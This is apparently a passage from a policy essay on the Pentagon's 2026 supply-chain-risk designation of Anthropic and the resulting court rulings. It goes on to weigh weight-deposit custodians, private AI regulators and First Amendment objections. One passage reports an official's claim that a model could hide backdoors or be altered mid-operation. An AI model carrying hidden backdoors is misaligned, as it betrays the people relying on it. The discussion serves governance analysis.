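Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once a customer had deployed it. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce them.

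If a custodian legally promised to use a deposit only for safety tests, the developer would have no way to check that it kept the promise, much as with a promise from the Pentagon.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3.

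Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later described a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

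Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology. A commander could reasonably choose another supplier to avoid being refused in the middle of an operation. But the court found that Hegseth's original announcement went much further, barring every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

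### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before acting, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

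On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The designation relied on a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on regulation.

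CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that much depends on the meaning of "manipulate." The majority took it to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, even without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

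On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

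The courts disagree about whether the Pentagon broke the law, but the record shows officials using a security power to punish or exclude a company over contract terms. This supports the critics' prediction that officials will use their leverage for purposes other than protecting the public from a dangerous model, although none of the leverage in this case came from a deposit.

The appeals court also pointed out a limit on how useful a deposit would be to the Pentagon. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and the majority said the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". A stored copy would free officials from relying on the developer for a few months, but then they would want a newer model.

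The wait for a court ruling matters to developers too. The California ruling came 177 days after Hegseth signed the designation, and the Washington ruling came after 206 days. If officials blocked a new model and its developer won in court six months later, open-weight models might have caught up by then.

### Safeguards for a deposit

If Congress created a custodian that was legally allowed to use deposited models only for safety tests, the law would also have to protect the deposit from the government's other powers. For example, a future secretary might try to obtain the custodian's copy under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth has threatened to use.

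Splitting the decryption key would add a technical limit to the legal one. If the custodian, a court and the developer each held a share, and opening the deposit required any two shares, the custodian could not open it without the court or the developer knowing. It could still open the deposit over the developer's objection if the court agreed.

Once the model is running, access logs become more important. The custodian could record every prompt, the name of everyone present and the reason for each test, and send a hash of the log to an outside inspector every day. But the inspector can't easily tell a test of hacking skill from actual hacking. An analyst who asks the model to find flaws in a particular router's software, for example, may be measuring the model or preparing an attack on someone who owns that router. Limiting testers to an approved set of targets would make misuse easier to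 spot.

Officials could publish their criteria without helping attackers. For example, they could announce that they will review any model that completes a certain kind of simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but keep the simulation secret. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to request information and evaluate models are set out in a published law.

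Written reasons help only if someone independent reads them. The law in the California case already required Hegseth to find in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He said so in his letter, but the judge found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. The requirement didn't prevent the designation, but it gave the court a written claim to check against the record.

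An appeal has to be fast to be useful, and ideally it should come before the order takes effect. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Hegseth didn't reject the company's request for reconsideration until June 3, three months after the designation. Congress could require a decision on a blocked model's appeal within two weeks, and let officials block a model before hearing objections only in an emergency.

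Expiry dates on orders to block a model would protect developers from officials who do nothing. Sexton wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. If an order lapsed after 30 days, officials would have to justify renewing it, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for them to lift it. But officials could keep renewing the order with the same justification, so a judge should have to approve any renewal after the first.

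### A standards body paid for by industry

Some AI leaders want to move the decisions further from politicians. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in which independent technical experts would review models. The federal government would oversee the body and AI companies would pay for it. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal.

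Hassabis compared the body to FINRA, a private regulator that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear what the regulator would test or who would fund it.

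Industry money would let the body pay for chips and staff that CAISI can't afford. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, just over half of the $27 million that 20 thorough evaluations a year might cost. But companies that pay for a regulator can also influence it. The largest developers might favor expensive tests that smaller rivals would struggle to complete. The heads of three other technology companies have praised the plan, but their support doesn't show whether it would benefit anyone else.

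The plan also leaves open who could stop a release. If the experts only advised the government, a politician would still decide, which is a problem with the FRONTIER Act. Its private verifiers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend the model. If the experts could block models themselves, the courts might object. In 2024, the appeals court in Washington found that a brokerage firm would probably win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

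### Competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several private regulators instead of one. A government commission would license them, and each would write its own safety standards and audit its developers every year. Developers could choose a regulator or stay out. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

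Ball objects to a central regulator mainly because it would give every interest group one place to apply pressure. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reasons to slow AI that competes with them, and a single agency could slow it for the whole country. He also doubts that a government agency would adopt new technology quickly enough or get adequate funding from Congress.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's plan, if a regulator overlooked serious problems at one developer, the commission could revoke the regulator's license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But the power to revoke licenses also gives the commission considerable leverage, since a threat against one regulator would worry all its clients. Ball tries to limit this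 leverage by giving the commission narrow powers and no broad authority to write rules.

A private regulator could hold a deposit, and it would have no army or spy agency that wanted to use the model. But if several regulators each kept models in their own vaults, thieves would have more places to attack. And since joining is optional, the developer that most needed testing could refuse to deposit anything. Ball still expects developers to give models to the government for national security tests before release, so his plan would reduce the government's role without ending it.

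### Constitutional objections

American law is unsettled on whether model weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mostly don't, because people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct a machine. An article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, argues instead that language models are made from expression and model it, so they have a claim to the strictest constitutional protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, denying that a chatbot's answers are messages from one person to another but accepting that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

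A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the American government required a license to export encryption software. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the requirement violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the judges never settled the question.

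If weights count as speech, a law that requires permission to publish them would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. A licensing system with expiry dates and a fast appeal would have a better chance of meeting that standard. This is also a practical reason to follow Vagle's advice and build in such protections from the start.

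A law that only required a deposit would be easier to defend, because the developer could publish or sell the model whenever it liked. The deposit might still raise a property claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets given to a regulator can be property under the Constitution. The government might owe compensation if it promised confidentiality and then broke the promise, but not if the company knew when it handed over the secrets how the government could use or disclose them. A clear promise to use deposits only for safety tests would therefore give developers a stronger claim if officials broke it.

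Developers also have free speech rights that don't depend on whether weights count as speech. Judge Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for what its leaders said in public, and a regulator that delayed a model for the same reason could face the same claim.

### Four questions for four systems

| | China | US framework | New York's law | Hassabis proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do officials or experts test? | A chatbot's answers, mainly for forbidden content | Hacking ability | Nothing; developers file details and report incidents | Dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
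| Who may use the copy? | The known procedure involves no copy | Unclear; the order mentions only "access", and the NSA wants to use the models | The state holds no copy | Claims Journal describes no deposit |
| Are the criteria public? | Partly; the national standard is public, but officials' questions are secret | No, the threshold is classified | Yes, the law sets them | Not settled |
| Is there an appeal? | None in the known procedure; companies change the model and resubmit | None published | Yes, under the state's general law on challenging agencies | Not described, though firms can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC |

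New York's system is the easiest to challenge, but its officials would learn the least about what a model can do. The US framework tests for a more serious danger than China's system does, though developers can read more of China's criteria. The US government could publish its threshold and create an appeals process without weakening any of its tests.
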